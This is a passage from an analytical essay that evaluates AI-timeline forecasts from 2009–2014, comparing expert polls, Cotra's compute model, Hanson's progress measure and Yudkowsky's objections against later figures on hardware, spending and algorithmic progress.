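The 2012–13 poll does best, or ties for best, in all three years. The 2011 poll does better than the person who knows nothing only if human-level AI arrives in 2035. Its respondents put a lot of probability on the next century, with a 90% date of 2150, which helps its score only if human-level AI arrives very late. It would do better than the 2012–13 poll for an arrival after 2075.

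These differences are smaller than they look. The polls used different definitions, which could put the arrival in different years. The straight lines also exaggerate the differences, especially for the 2011 poll, where they make the yearly chance jump from 0.6% to 1.8% in 2028, which respondents are unlikely to have believed. If the yearly chance climbs steadily from zero in 2011 and still adds up to 10% by 2028, the figure for 2027 is about 1.1% and the score improves from −7.4 to about −6.5. That halves the gap in score with the 2012–13 poll without changing any of the dates people gave.

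The same method can score the years that have already passed. If human-level AI did not exist by the end of 2026, the 2011 poll scores better by a factor of about 1.1, because it gave this outcome a 91% chance and the 2012–13 poll gave it 81%. If human-level AI arrived during 2026, the later poll scores better by a factor of nearly four. People who agree about what AI can do but disagree about whether it meets the definition will therefore disagree about which poll is doing better.

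### What a single arrival could show

A good score in one year doesn't make somebody a good forecaster. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many forecasts. Human-level AI will either arrive by a given year or not, so one forecast that gave it a 10% chance can't show whether the forecaster was well calibrated.

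Calibration is easier to judge with more forecasts. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20 unrelated events a 10% chance each, about two should happen. There is a 12% chance that none will, so that result would prove little. But if eight happen, the forecaster's probabilities are almost certainly too low, because a well-calibrated forecaster would see eight or more in only about one of every 2,400 such sets.

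The polls don't provide a set like that, because nearly all their dates were for one event or versions of it. The three milestones of 2009 are a little better because they are different achievements, and each happened before the date by which the experts gave it a one-in-three chance. But much the same kind of language model chats with judges, takes school exams and proves theorems, so one surprise about how well these models would work can explain why all three came early.

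When a 10% date passes without human-level AI, the forecast hasn't failed, because it gave that outcome a 90% chance. The median respondent in the 2012–13 poll, for example, gave 2022 as the 10% date. A sceptic who saw only a 1% chance of human-level AI by then gave its absence a 99% chance, so the evidence favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1. If human-level AI had existed by 2022, the evidence would have favoured the median respondent by a factor of ten.

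Even well-calibrated forecasters will see about nine in ten of their 10% dates pass without the predicted event, so a passed 10% date does not by itself show that a forecast was wrong. An early arrival would not by itself show this either. If human-level AI arrives in 2027, it will have arrived by a year for which the estimated chance was about 21% in the 2012–13 poll and about 9% in the 2011 poll. Events to which well-calibrated forecasters give a 9% chance should happen about once in every eleven tries.

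## Wrong inputs: computing power, spending and algorithms

Assumptions about chips, budgets or algorithms can prove wrong whether or not human-level AI has arrived. Forecasters between 2009 and 2014 seldom stated these assumptions as yearly rates, but their models, poll answers and arguments show roughly what they expected. Since then, chips have improved at close to the pace forecasters were used to, while spending has grown and algorithms have improved far faster than they allowed for.

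The three inputs multiply together. Researchers usually track effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. If it grows $g$-fold a year, and human-level AI needs $10^n$ times as much of it as the largest model so far, the wait in years is

$$\frac{n}{\log_{10} g}.$$

The best-documented case of a wrong $g$ is Cotra's 2020 model, whose median estimate was about 2052. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the model's assumptions with later figures from Epoch AI. The model assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. Epoch's figure, which is based partly on companies' plans for the next few years, is 10.7-fold.

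A hypothetical example shows how this affects an estimated date. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ operations to train. If human-level AI required a trillion ($10^{12}$) times as much computation, it would take the equivalent of $10^{35}$ operations. Nobody knows the true multiple.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
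| 1.4-fold (computing doubles every two years and nothing else changes) | 80 | 2100 |
| 3.6-fold (Cotra's assumption) | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold (Epoch AI's figures) | 12 | 2032 |

The first row represents a forecaster who considers only Moore's law. The Uncertain Future's hardware calculation was close to this, because it used a fixed budget for the AI project.

### Chips near the size of atoms

One of Shulman's main reasons for a late date was that chip components would reach the size of atoms between about 2023 and 2033, and that Moore's law might then falter. In the first half of the 2020s, the computing power that a dollar buys for AI rose by something like 35 to 60% a year, which is a doubling every 18 to 28 months. The traditional pace of Moore's law is a doubling every 18 months, so AI hardware has improved either about as fast as that or somewhat more slowly. These rates don't show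 the dramatic slowdown that Shulman expected at some point in the century, although his window has seven years left. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's model came pretty close on the price of computing.

Chip makers have also produced more chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs, which are chips designed for AI, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the total computing power shipped doubled. Most of that increase came from the larger number of chips, even though buyers were moving to a newer type and the average chip was about 21% more powerful than in the previous quarter.

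If the price of computing had stopped falling in 2020, while spending and algorithms grew as they did, the twelve factors of ten would take 13 to 15 years instead of 12. Under the assumptions in the first row of the table, the same halt would mean that human-level AI never arrived. Shulman's worry about hardware was reasonable and may yet prove correct, but it could justify a date near 2080 only if not much else was going to improve.

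The timing of a slowdown also matters. In 2021 a LessWrong commenter, jacob_cannell, thought that Moore's law was petering out, but that computers had roughly caught up with the brain or soon would. If so, most of the remaining uncertainty is about software, and it doesn't matter much that hardware has stopped improving.

### A hundred billion dollars a year

Pollsters at the 2009 AGI conference asked respondents how massive funding would change their predicted dates for human-level AI. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* gives the amount as \$100 billion a year, but AI Impacts notes that some forms said \$1 billion because of a typing error. It also notes that predictions changed by only a few years. Respondents seem to have expected little effect from either amount, so the error probably made little difference to the results.

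Many respondents thought that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people, which money doesn't buy. Several even expected massive funding to slow the work down, because scholars would turn to fundraising and administration. One thought it would corrupt the field and suppress dissent in the long run. Another argued that each generation of tools depends on the one before, so they would need time to mature even in a crash programme. Respondents also had in mind Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had followed a single approach with plenty of money and failed. Several recommended giving modest sums to groups with different ideas. Baum and colleagues likewise reported that the experts were most sceptical of massive funding when it went to only a few approaches.

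The pollsters thought these opinions were probably sincere, since the respondents were the people who would have received the money. That seems right, but the reasons the pollsters quote are all about researchers, ideas and tools, not the amount of computing power that \$100 billion would buy.

AI received the money anyway, and most of it went to one approach, large neural networks. OpenAI calculated in 2018 that the computation used in the largest AI projects had doubled every three and a half months since 2012. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017, used tens of thousands of times as much computation as the image-recognition network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Moore's law accounts for a factor of about ten over those five years. By 2025, investment in AI had reached hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so the pollsters' fantastic sum was by then fairly low. According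 to Epoch AI (2026), AI companies with combined yearly revenues in the tens of billions of dollars were building single data centres that cost a similar amount.

The experts may still have been right that more money would have made little difference in 2009. Nobody then had a method that reliably turned more computation into more general ability, and much of a sudden \$100 billion might well have gone to administrators and dead ends. Investors later paid for bigger models largely because smaller ones had worked. But the respondents were giving dates decades ahead, so they should have allowed for somebody finding a method that could make good use of the money.

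Spending also affects the date more than chips do. By Epoch's figures, the physical computation used for training grows 3.6-fold a year. (Cotra happened to assume the same rate for *effective* compute, which includes algorithmic progress.) If the falling price of computing accounts for a factor of 1.35 to 1.6, bigger budgets and longer training runs account for the other 2.2 to 2.7. Without growth in budgets and training time, closing the gap of twelve factors of ten would take 18 to 20 years instead of 12.

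This growth can't last, because budgets that more than double every year soon exceed what any company can raise. At the recent pace, a leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for each new generation of models soon after 2030. If budgets stop growing and training runs stop getting longer in 2030, while the other inputs carry on, the date in the example becomes only about a year later, because most of the gap will have closed by then. With a gap of fifteen factors of ten, the date moves from 2035 to 2037 or 2038. The end of the spending boom therefore gives people who already think human-level AI is a long way off more reason than others to push their dates later.

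### Algorithms

Some evidence about algorithms was available by 2013, when *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace's report for MIRI, measured how much programs had improved in several fields, mostly outside machine learning. Cotra's 2020 model didn't use these results in detail because they were hard to convert into the quantity it needed, how quickly the computation required for a fixed task falls. Christiano, who was familiar with the results, thought they were consistent with that computation halving every 13 to 36 months.

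Over a decade, a halving every 36 months makes algorithms 10 times more efficient, and a halving every 13 months makes them about 600 times more efficient. The results may have been too favourable, since people rarely study progress in fields where it has stalled, such as file compression.

Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who had retrained image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019. The newest needed 44 times less computation than the 2012 ImageNet winner to reach the same accuracy, so the computation required had halved roughly every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate, a halving every two to three years, because the image tasks were narrow and had simple benchmarks that many researchers were directly trying to beat. Nobody could yet work that directly on a machine that would transform the economy, and building one might also require separate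 advances in vision, language and movement.

The reasoning was sensible, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the assumed improvement as 30% a year and the measured one as 200%, or threefold. It attributes the gap to how heavily the measured speed depends on the task. Matching the 2012 ImageNet winner had become easy, and researchers had already found most of the large savings on that task, but they had much more left to find at the frontier.

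Most of the error in Cotra's growth rate comes from the figure for algorithms. Replacing only that figure with the measured rate cuts the wait in the example from 22 years to 13. If only the figures for physical computation are corrected, the wait is still 18 years. John Crox put Epoch's figures into a related model by Tom Davidson, which had given a median of 2043, and got 2030.

Cotra had said that she spent the least time on the algorithms part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that a complicated-looking model can depend on one or two guesses, and gave the algorithms estimate as an example, though his main target was Moore's law. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that the model used single values for key rates instead of distributions. This made it overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median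 forecast of 2026. The Uncertain Future used distributions, but it had no input for better learning methods.

The threefold figure is now the standard one. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) traces it to a 2024 paper by Ho and others, based on models from 2012 to 2023. The figure covers pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. The same team's later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), estimated a faster rate of about sixfold a year. It combined many benchmarks statistically to put models from different years on one scale of ability. Ordinary benchmarks measure long trends poorly, because a weak model and a terrible one may both score zero, and a few years later every new model scores close to full marks.

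| Estimate | Computation for the same result halves every | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Grace's six fields, as Christiano read them | 13 to 36 months | 10 to 600 times |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 16 months | 180 times |
| Cotra's assumption in 2020 | 24 to 36 months | 10 to 32 times |
| Threefold a year | 7.6 months | 59,000 times |
| Sixfold a year | 4.6 months | 60 million times |

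The ten-year gains show how much a seemingly small error in a yearly rate can compound. In the example that requires twelve factors of ten, with physical computation growing 3.6-fold a year, Grace's range for algorithmic progress gives a wait of 14 to 18 years. A threefold yearly rate gives 12 years, and a sixfold rate gives 9. Relying on Grace's figures in 2013 would therefore have distorted a forecast much less than ignoring algorithms or budgets.

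MIRI's own estimate for 2023 to 2025 is far higher, at 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It measures "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly developers learn to match an existing level of ability with less computation. This is probably easier than reaching that level first, so the figure shouldn't be used in the formula above. The estimate also depends heavily on including two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their makers are widely believed to have used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could beat them with far less.

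Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, which supports the higher estimates. He also revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and that outsiders' estimates had typically been too high. That is less than a thousand times GPT-3's $10^{23}$, an increase of under 3.2-fold a year over six years. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would have produced an increase of about 2,200-fold. Other companies may have used more computation, but if outsiders overestimated how much recent models used, they also underestimated the contribution of algorithms.

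"Dominated" can mean a share not far above half. If growth in effective compute is measured in factors of ten, algorithms account for 46% of it at the threefold rate and 58% at the sixfold rate. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Better algorithms and bigger budgets are also hard to separate because the effect of an algorithm can depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In an invented example, one technique saves about 10% in a run of $10^{20}$ operations but makes a run of $10^{25}$ operations four times as efficient. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the size of the runs used to measure it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a real case,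 the switch in 2017 and 2018 from an older kind of language network to the Transformer, the design behind current models. The Transformer's advantage was huge and grew with scale. A researcher with a 2010 budget might have tried some of these ideas and seen little reason to continue. This makes the AGI-09 respondents' answer look worse, because they treated ideas and money as alternatives.

### Yudkowsky's objection

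Some people doubted that calculations like these could predict when AGI would arrive. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, criticized Cotra's model in an imaginary dialogue that begins with Moravec in 1988. He had argued in 2013 that predictable hardware progress can't give a date if the computing power AGI requires is unknown. He now added that this requirement falls as people learn more about building minds, and that nobody knows how to graph that knowledge.

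Cotra's model did account for better algorithms, by assuming that the computation required would fall steadily. Yudkowsky replied that progress doesn't work that way. At the assumed rate, algorithms had become about fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. He found it absurd that a team with the methods of 2006 and fifty times the computing power could therefore have matched any AI of 2021. He argued that new methods use computing power differently, so the amount an old method would need is a poor guide to the amount a new one will need. If AGI came around 2040, he expected its builders to get there "via some route that you don't know how to take". Since people would keep looking for routes that needed less computation, he thought the model's date was probably too late.

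Karnofsky, whose organisation had published the model, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that it was meant to estimate when one expensive route would become affordable, not to predict which route developers would take. By then somebody will probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one, so the estimate is a soft upper limit on the date. Yudkowsky had anticipated this answer and objected that the limit holds only if the expensive route works. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would stall not far above GPT-3's level.

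Karnofsky's view has held up better on that point. Language models descended from GPT-3 have far surpassed it, with important additions such as reinforcement learning. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds no change of method up to 2026 large enough to upset the measurements. It also credits Yudkowsky for the direction of his forecast. He had said in effect that AGI would come before the 2050s, either because current methods succeeded quickly or because somebody found better ones, and the first now looks likely.

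Both arguments implied an earlier date than the model's, but Karnofsky's own median was about 2060. He said that he and Cotra tended to adjust towards later dates because such a large claim carries a burden of proof. Cotra's choice of a slow rate for algorithms was a similar adjustment. Each adjustment was defensible alone, but both made the forecast later, and nothing in the evidence offset them.

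Moravec's forecast, the dialogue's main example of failure, may not have failed either. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec predicted AGI for about 2010. In the comments, Kokotajlo cited a passage in Moravec's book that puts "human equivalence" forty years away, in 2028, and Christiano thought that 2010 was only Moravec's date for a sufficiently powerful supercomputer. If they are right, Moravec's 1988 forecast, which relied mainly on computing power, may turn out more accurate than nearly all of those made between 2009 and 2014.

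In the most popular comment, Shulman wrote that computing power had grown by many factors of ten over the history of AI, and the number of researchers by only a few. Better hardware had also led to much of the progress in software, by allowing more experiments and making new kinds of program worth writing. He concluded that computing power was the biggest source of change and deserved the most attention from forecasters.

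Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, asked how this could be true when no plausible amount of computing power would let the chatbot ELIZA compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm has a range within which more computation helps, and that much of the value of a new algorithm comes from its range extending further.

Christiano's chess data fit this idea. He compared Fritz, the program that won the world computer championship in 1995, with a modern program. Modern software could have won that tournament on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget, and modern hardware on much less than a thousandth. By that standard, hardware had contributed more. But if the goal is to play at the level of 2015, software looks far more important, because the old program can't make good use of modern amounts of computation. The share of progress that came from algorithms therefore depends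 on the level of performance chosen for the comparison.

Yudkowsky was right that the size of the gap is unknown, but how much this weakens a forecast depends on how fast effective compute is growing. If the gap is a thousand times larger than expected, human-level AI is delayed by twenty years when effective compute doubles every two years, but by only three when it grows 10.7-fold a year. His objection is almost enough to reject a date based on Moore's law alone, but it is much less serious for a date that falls within a period of rapid growth.

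## Wrong methods: the expected route, slow task curves and past failures

Many forecasters expected AI to come from something other than chips and budgets, so better figures for those would not have helped them. In the 2012–13 poll, before asking for any dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. Respondents could choose any number of 17 answers. The table lists ten of them, with a rough judgement of how much each contributed to the leading AI systems of 2026.

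| Answer | Ticked by | Part in the leading systems of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% | Little direct part |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (programs that join separate modules for memory, planning and so on) | 42.0% | Some likeness to the software around AI agents |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0% | Little direct part |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% | The core |
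| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% | Essential |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% | Essential |
| Methods currently completely unknown | 32.5% | Arguably the Transformer, from 2017 |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% | None |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% | Mostly as checkers, in languages such as Lean |
| Bayesian nets | 2.6% | Hardly any |

Companies build these systems by pretraining a very large neural network on text and then improving it with reinforcement learning. Todd counts these as two of the four drivers of recent progress, along with extra computation while a model works on an answer and the software that lets it act as an agent. Reinforcement learning wasn't among the 17 answers.

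The experts were closer than the ranking suggests. Networks, hardware and data came fourth, fifth and sixth, and only about 14 people separated neural networks from cognitive science at the top. But the method that worked needed all three together, and the published figures don't show how many people ticked all three. If the choices were unrelated, the share would be

$$0.396 \times 0.373 \times 0.355 \approx 5\%,$$

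or about nine of the 170. If the same people tended to tick all of them, it could be as high as 35%.

Some of the answers seem inconsistent. About 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only seven ticked "never" for the 50% date. Perhaps many of the 30 meant that no *single* method would be enough.

### Understanding the mind first

Someone who expects AI to come from cognitive science or neuroscience probably thinks people must understand thinking before they can build a machine that thinks. The organisers of AI@50 built this assumption into a question in 2006. They asked when people would understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Half of the 89 voters chose "within the next 100 years or more" or "never". Anyone who agrees with that half and thinks AI has to wait for this understanding will almost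 inevitably predict a late date for AI.

Developers built language models without knowing how the brain produces thought. They still don't know, and they only partly understand what happens inside their own models.

The 2011 conference poll asked how similar the first human-level AI would be to the human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom report that 32 people answered. Eight chose "extremely close to biology", meaning whole brain emulation, twelve chose "substantially inspired by biology", and twelve chose "completely artificial", as different from a brain as a plane is from a bird. The group had no clear favorite. If the three options were equally popular among such people in general, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 60% of the time. The group was similarly undecided about whether industry, academia or the military would build it first. The participants at AGI-09 had a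 clearer preference, for designs that combined several approaches.

Today's models would fit either of the last two options. Their artificial neurons are loosely based on real ones, but nobody copied the wiring of a brain. The first human-level AI now looks likely to descend from these models, in which case the eight who chose emulation will be wrong. Nobody has emulated even a mouse's brain. The fastest supercomputers passed $10^{18}$ operations a second in 2022, the lowest of the three plausible requirements in the 2008 roadmap, so computing power may no longer be the main obstacle. Scanning a brain and turning the scan into a working model are still unsolved problems.

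It was reasonable to take emulation seriously in 2011, because everyone knew that brains work and the roadmap had set out the steps for copying one. There was no comparable argument for large neural networks. They won the ImageNet contest only in autumn 2012, and labelling photographs was still far from writing a legal brief. Aaronson writes in *On being wrong about AI* that progress since then has been "almost entirely empirical", meaning that the evidence came from building the systems. He changed his own mind only when he saw that evidence, sometime during the pandemic. A forecaster in 2012 could hardly have worked out that this approach would win.

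That forecaster could still have allowed for it. A third of the respondents to the 2012–13 poll sensibly ticked the option for methods that were completely unknown at the time.

Expecting the wrong route apparently did not delay the dates in the polls much. Müller and Bostrom had asked about approaches partly to see whether people who favoured a particular one would give later dates, and they found no relevant correlation. The group with more support for emulation even gave earlier dates. Emulation was supported by 46% of the AGI participants, whose median date was 2040, and by none of the most-cited researchers, whose median was 2050. The wrong route had a greater effect on models like Sandberg's, where a date for one route could be mistaken for a date for AI.

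### Hanson's measure

Shulman had cited Robin Hanson's measure of progress among his reasons for a late date. Hanson had been an AI researcher at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993 and was later a research associate at FHI. After presenting a paper at a 2012 conference on probability in AI, he looked back over about twenty years in *AI Progress Estimate*. The demonstration that impressed him most at the conference was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges found 26.7% of its sentences true, and 7.9% described something that mattered in the video. Hanson thought this was pretty good for such a hard problem.

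He then asked how far the field had come since the early 1990s, as a share of the distance from its starting point to human ability. His own guess was 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. If a field covers a share $f$ of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, the whole distance takes

$$\frac{20}{f} \text{ years}.$$

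At 10%, reaching human level would take 200 years in total, of which 180 were still to come, so the field would get there in 2192. At 5%, it would take 400 years, and the date would be 2392. Hanson suspected that the figure was typical of AI and concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe a great many centuries.

Over the next five years he put the question to specialists he met at conferences and meetings. These are some of their answers.

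| Researcher, year | Field | Share covered in 20 years | Pace | Implied years for the whole distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | Steady | 400 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Representing knowledge | 10% | Steady | 200 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Language | 20% | Not given | 100 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Grasping objects with robots | Under 1% | Accelerating | Over 2,000 |
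| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Reasoning with constraints | 10% | Slowing | 200 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | Accelerating for five years | 200 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 4,000 |

The method has the advantage of asking people about work they know at first hand, rather than asking them to imagine a machine that nobody has built. But "human level" meant different things to different people. Rossi put reasoning with constraints a tenth of the way to human level, while Kautz and Boi Faltings said that programs for satisfying constraints (fitting a timetable together, for example) had passed human ability twenty years earlier, and Cardie and Kautz differed by a century on language.

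Everyone who reported acceleration did so in May 2014 or later, when deep learning was spreading through the field. Hanson recorded these reports, but his calculation did not take them into account.

Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, pointed out that experts seemed to contradict themselves. They put human-level AI thirty or forty years away when pollsters asked for a date, but their answers to Hanson's questions about progress implied it would take centuries. One possible explanation was that Hanson's small sample happened to include people who worked in slow fields or were hard to impress.

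A larger survey supports her. In 2016 more than a hundred machine-learning researchers answered a version of Hanson's question, and 67% said progress in their area was speeding up. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies the same arithmetic to both sets of answers, counting from 2020 and assuming that human-level AI arrives when the median field gets there. The result is 372 years for Hanson's sample and 36 for the larger one. The median answer to the direct question in the 2016 survey was also 36 years from 2020, so the two methods agree in that sample.

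Hanson replied that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Experience does affect the result. Answers from the 2016 respondents with that much experience imply 142 years, while answers from those with less than ten years imply 24. But the experienced group had only eight people, and accelerating progress could explain the gap. Suppose a field covers 2% of the distance in one decade and 8% in the next. Someone who worked through both decades reports 10% in twenty years, which leaves 180 years to go at that rate. Someone who arrived halfway reports 8 of the remaining 98 points in ten years, which leaves about 112. Both reports are accurate, but the newcomer's is a better measure of the field's current speed.

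### When one method improves everything

Like Shulman's trends for separate tasks, Hanson's extrapolation is weak because a single discovery can speed up many fields at once. Suppose each of ten fields has a 10% chance per decade of a discovery that brings it to human level, or 19% over twenty years. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that at least half the fields reach human level in twenty years is about 3%. If a single discovery would bring all ten there, the chance is 19%. The history of any one field would look the same in both cases, so nobody could tell which case was true by asking specialists how far their own field had come.

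Neural networks proved much closer to the second case. The same kind of model now translates, writes programs, proves theorems and describes pictures. Mitchell's field had studied puzzles such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to?" Roughly ten years after her answer of 5%, a general-purpose language model that had not been built for analogies solved nine out of ten such puzzles in an informal test.

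Hanson had told his respondents to judge their field as people conceived of it twenty years earlier. This was a sensible precaution, because people can always define a field in hindsight around whatever has gone well. But it didn't help with the problem here, which was progress that started in another field. His first estimate came from the study of probability in AI, whose best-known product, the Bayesian net, was the answer chosen least often in the 2012–13 poll.

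There is another difficulty, which has to do with effort. The computing power available to AI researchers had grown about a thousandfold in the twenty years before 2012. "The same pace" for another 380 years therefore means nineteen more periods like that one, and an increase of

$$1000^{19} = 10^{57}.$$

Nobody could build that much hardware, and evolution produced human intelligence with incomparably less, so it is reasonable to conclude that the percentages would have to rise faster at some point. If a field has covered 5% of the distance and its total doubles every five years, it will cover the rest in about 22 years.

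Hanson defended the measure in September 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He drew on a theory in psychology about how people think of distant and near things. People asked whether they will have a happy marriage say yes, but when asked whether things will work out with their current partner next week, they think of all the difficulties. Hanson argued that questions about AI in general get the first kind of answer, while questions about problems someone has been studying for twenty years get the second, which he trusted more. He also pointed to the gap between the dates experts gave for computers doing nearly everything and for most people losing their jobs.

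He is right about the inconsistency, and his question is an excellent way to challenge vague optimism. But he says past experience is a guide only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay similar, and that if they change, "past experience is not relevant". There was little reason in 2012 to think they had changed, but by 2019 they had changed a good deal. Four of his respondents had reported acceleration, and the computation used in the largest AI projects had been doubling every few months for years.

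Hanson's deeper reason was that he thought a mind was a collection of many specialised tools, like an industrial economy, so progress would come from many small innovations. He said that examples of a single innovation making a big difference to a system's performance could change his mind. A forecast depends on whether people have to invent each of these tools, and a general learning method finds them without being told what they are. His view may still be true of minds, since a trained network may well contain thousands of specialised tricks.

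Slow curves have been most accurate for robots, where Dollar had reported less than 1%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil expects AI to control robots well enough by 2027 to do a simple chore, folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

Hanson later gave an estimate that is earlier than his own measure implies. In an undated contribution to *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 was in the news, he gave a median of about 2150, with wide uncertainty, and said he was pretty sure that human-level AI wouldn't come within thirty years. He also thought an emulated brain was a bit more likely than a language model to get there first. In another post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected a transition to much faster economic growth "sometime in the next few centuries".

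### Learning from failed predictions

Part of Hanson's caution came from his own experience. In 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student, he read about some dramatic AI demonstrations, decided that machines must be close to human thinking, left his course and went to Silicon Valley. He writes that he was quite wrong, and that similar demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950. Shulman cited similar evidence in 2013: Moravec's failed predictions and the enthusiasm of people at AGI conferences.

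Past predictions that AI would come too soon don't by themselves show that the true date is later than people say now, because no prediction can be shown to be too late until AI arrives. Suppose that in 1970 a hundred forecasters each pick a different year from 1980 to 2079, and that human-level AI arrives in 2030. Their predictions are centred on the right date. Yet by the end of 2012, 33 of them have failed, all by being too early, so an observer at that point would see consistent over-optimism even though the group as a whole has no bias.

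The past failures were evidence of how hard the problem is. Programs that played chess or proved simple theorems in the 1950s and 1960s turned out not to be close to general intelligence. But forecasters in 2012 already knew this, and presumably took it into account when they chose their dates. Adding more decades to those dates because of the same failures counts the failures twice.

Discounting enthusiasts' forecasts has a similar limit. Someone who would have guessed 2060 without any polls might move to 2050 on hearing that attendees at an AGI conference predicted 2040. If that person then learns that only optimists attend such conferences, they should go back to 2060. Going on to 2080 would treat the enthusiasts' forecast as evidence against an early date. It can be legitimate to correct for enthusiasts' optimism, which AI Impacts estimated at two decades, but that correction applies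 to the enthusiasts' own dates and doesn't come from the failed predictions.

A record of large errors supports the wider range that Armstrong and Sotala recommended. A forecaster in 2012 might have a log-normal distribution for the wait until human-level AI, with a median of 28 years (2040) and about a two-thirds chance that the wait is between half and twice the median. After reading about sixty years of failed predictions, the forecaster might widen that two-thirds range to between a quarter and four times the median.

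| | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the probability | 2026 to 2068 | 2019 to 2124 |
| Human-level AI by 2026 | 16% | 31% |
| Human-level AI after 2100 | 5% | 20% |

The median hasn't moved, but the chance of a very late date is four times higher and the chance of an early one has almost doubled. With the exception of Armstrong, people who cited past failures in the early 2010s mostly discussed the higher chance of a very late date and not the higher chance of an early one.

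The direction of the errors has also changed. The predictions that failed before 2012 were necessarily too early, since a prediction could fail only once its date had passed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later reviewed an expert survey's forecasts for 32 AI milestones and judged that, on the whole, the survey had neither underestimated nor overhyped progress. By 2026 most forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred. Even for the heads of AI companies, Todd suggests only a modest correction, allowing six to eighteen months when they say something will happen in six. Adding thirty years to every date, as a lesson from the 1960s, would have produced very inaccurate forecasts.

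A rule of ignoring impressive demonstrations has a good record because most booms don't produce human-level AI. If booms come once a decade and human-level AI comes once in a century, the rule is right nine times out of ten but wrong in the one case that matters. A sceptic needs some way to notice that case. Hanson uses the share of the economy's pay that goes to AI, but that can only rise after customers have started to buy. Aaronson, who also started from doubt, asks what he would have thought twenty years ago if someone had sent back the news of September 2026. He would have agreed that it looked like the beginning of the Singularity, so he feels bound to say so now. He calls this the sceptical position of 2006, updated honestly. Doubt was reasonable then, but an honest sceptic had to let later evidence overturn it.

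### Early dates and their reasons

Yudkowsky's date of 2035 now looks unremarkable. In Patel's November debate, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, earlier than the 2045 he had once given for remote work alone. They disagreed less than Patel had expected. Erdil gave a chance of around 20% that an intelligence explosion would make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave a chance above 50%.

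If 2035 proves about right, that won't by itself show that Yudkowsky understood what was coming. He never published a derivation of the date, so the best available check on his reasoning is his list of what he would have to believe if AGI didn't arrive until 2120. Several items on the list are technologies that he would have expected to advance quickly.

Nanotechnology and brain emulation contributed nothing to the progress of the following years, and biotechnology produced no generation of enhanced researchers. Yudkowsky had mentioned protein folding as a sign of progress towards nanotechnology. DeepMind largely solved the prediction of protein structures in 2020 with a neural network, so this advance in protein science came from AI.

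He did better on machine learning. He thought it would be surprising if the methods then used to trade shares never became general. Machine learning did become general, though mostly through companies that trained networks on text and images. His list also included continued progress in chips, which has roughly happened, but it left out the huge increase in spending on computation.

His 2013 argument that an intelligence explosion could begin while AI was still bad at many things has held up better. In 2026 AI is strongest at coding, and it is already speeding up research at Anthropic. But he had expected the crucial step to be an insight into how to build minds. The systems that make his date plausible came instead from scaling up models like GPT-3, an approach he still doubted in 2021.

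This doesn't make the date worthless, because an early estimate can rest on the number of possible routes. Suppose there are five independent ways to human-level AI and each has a 13% chance of success by 2035. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.87^5 \approx 50\%.$$

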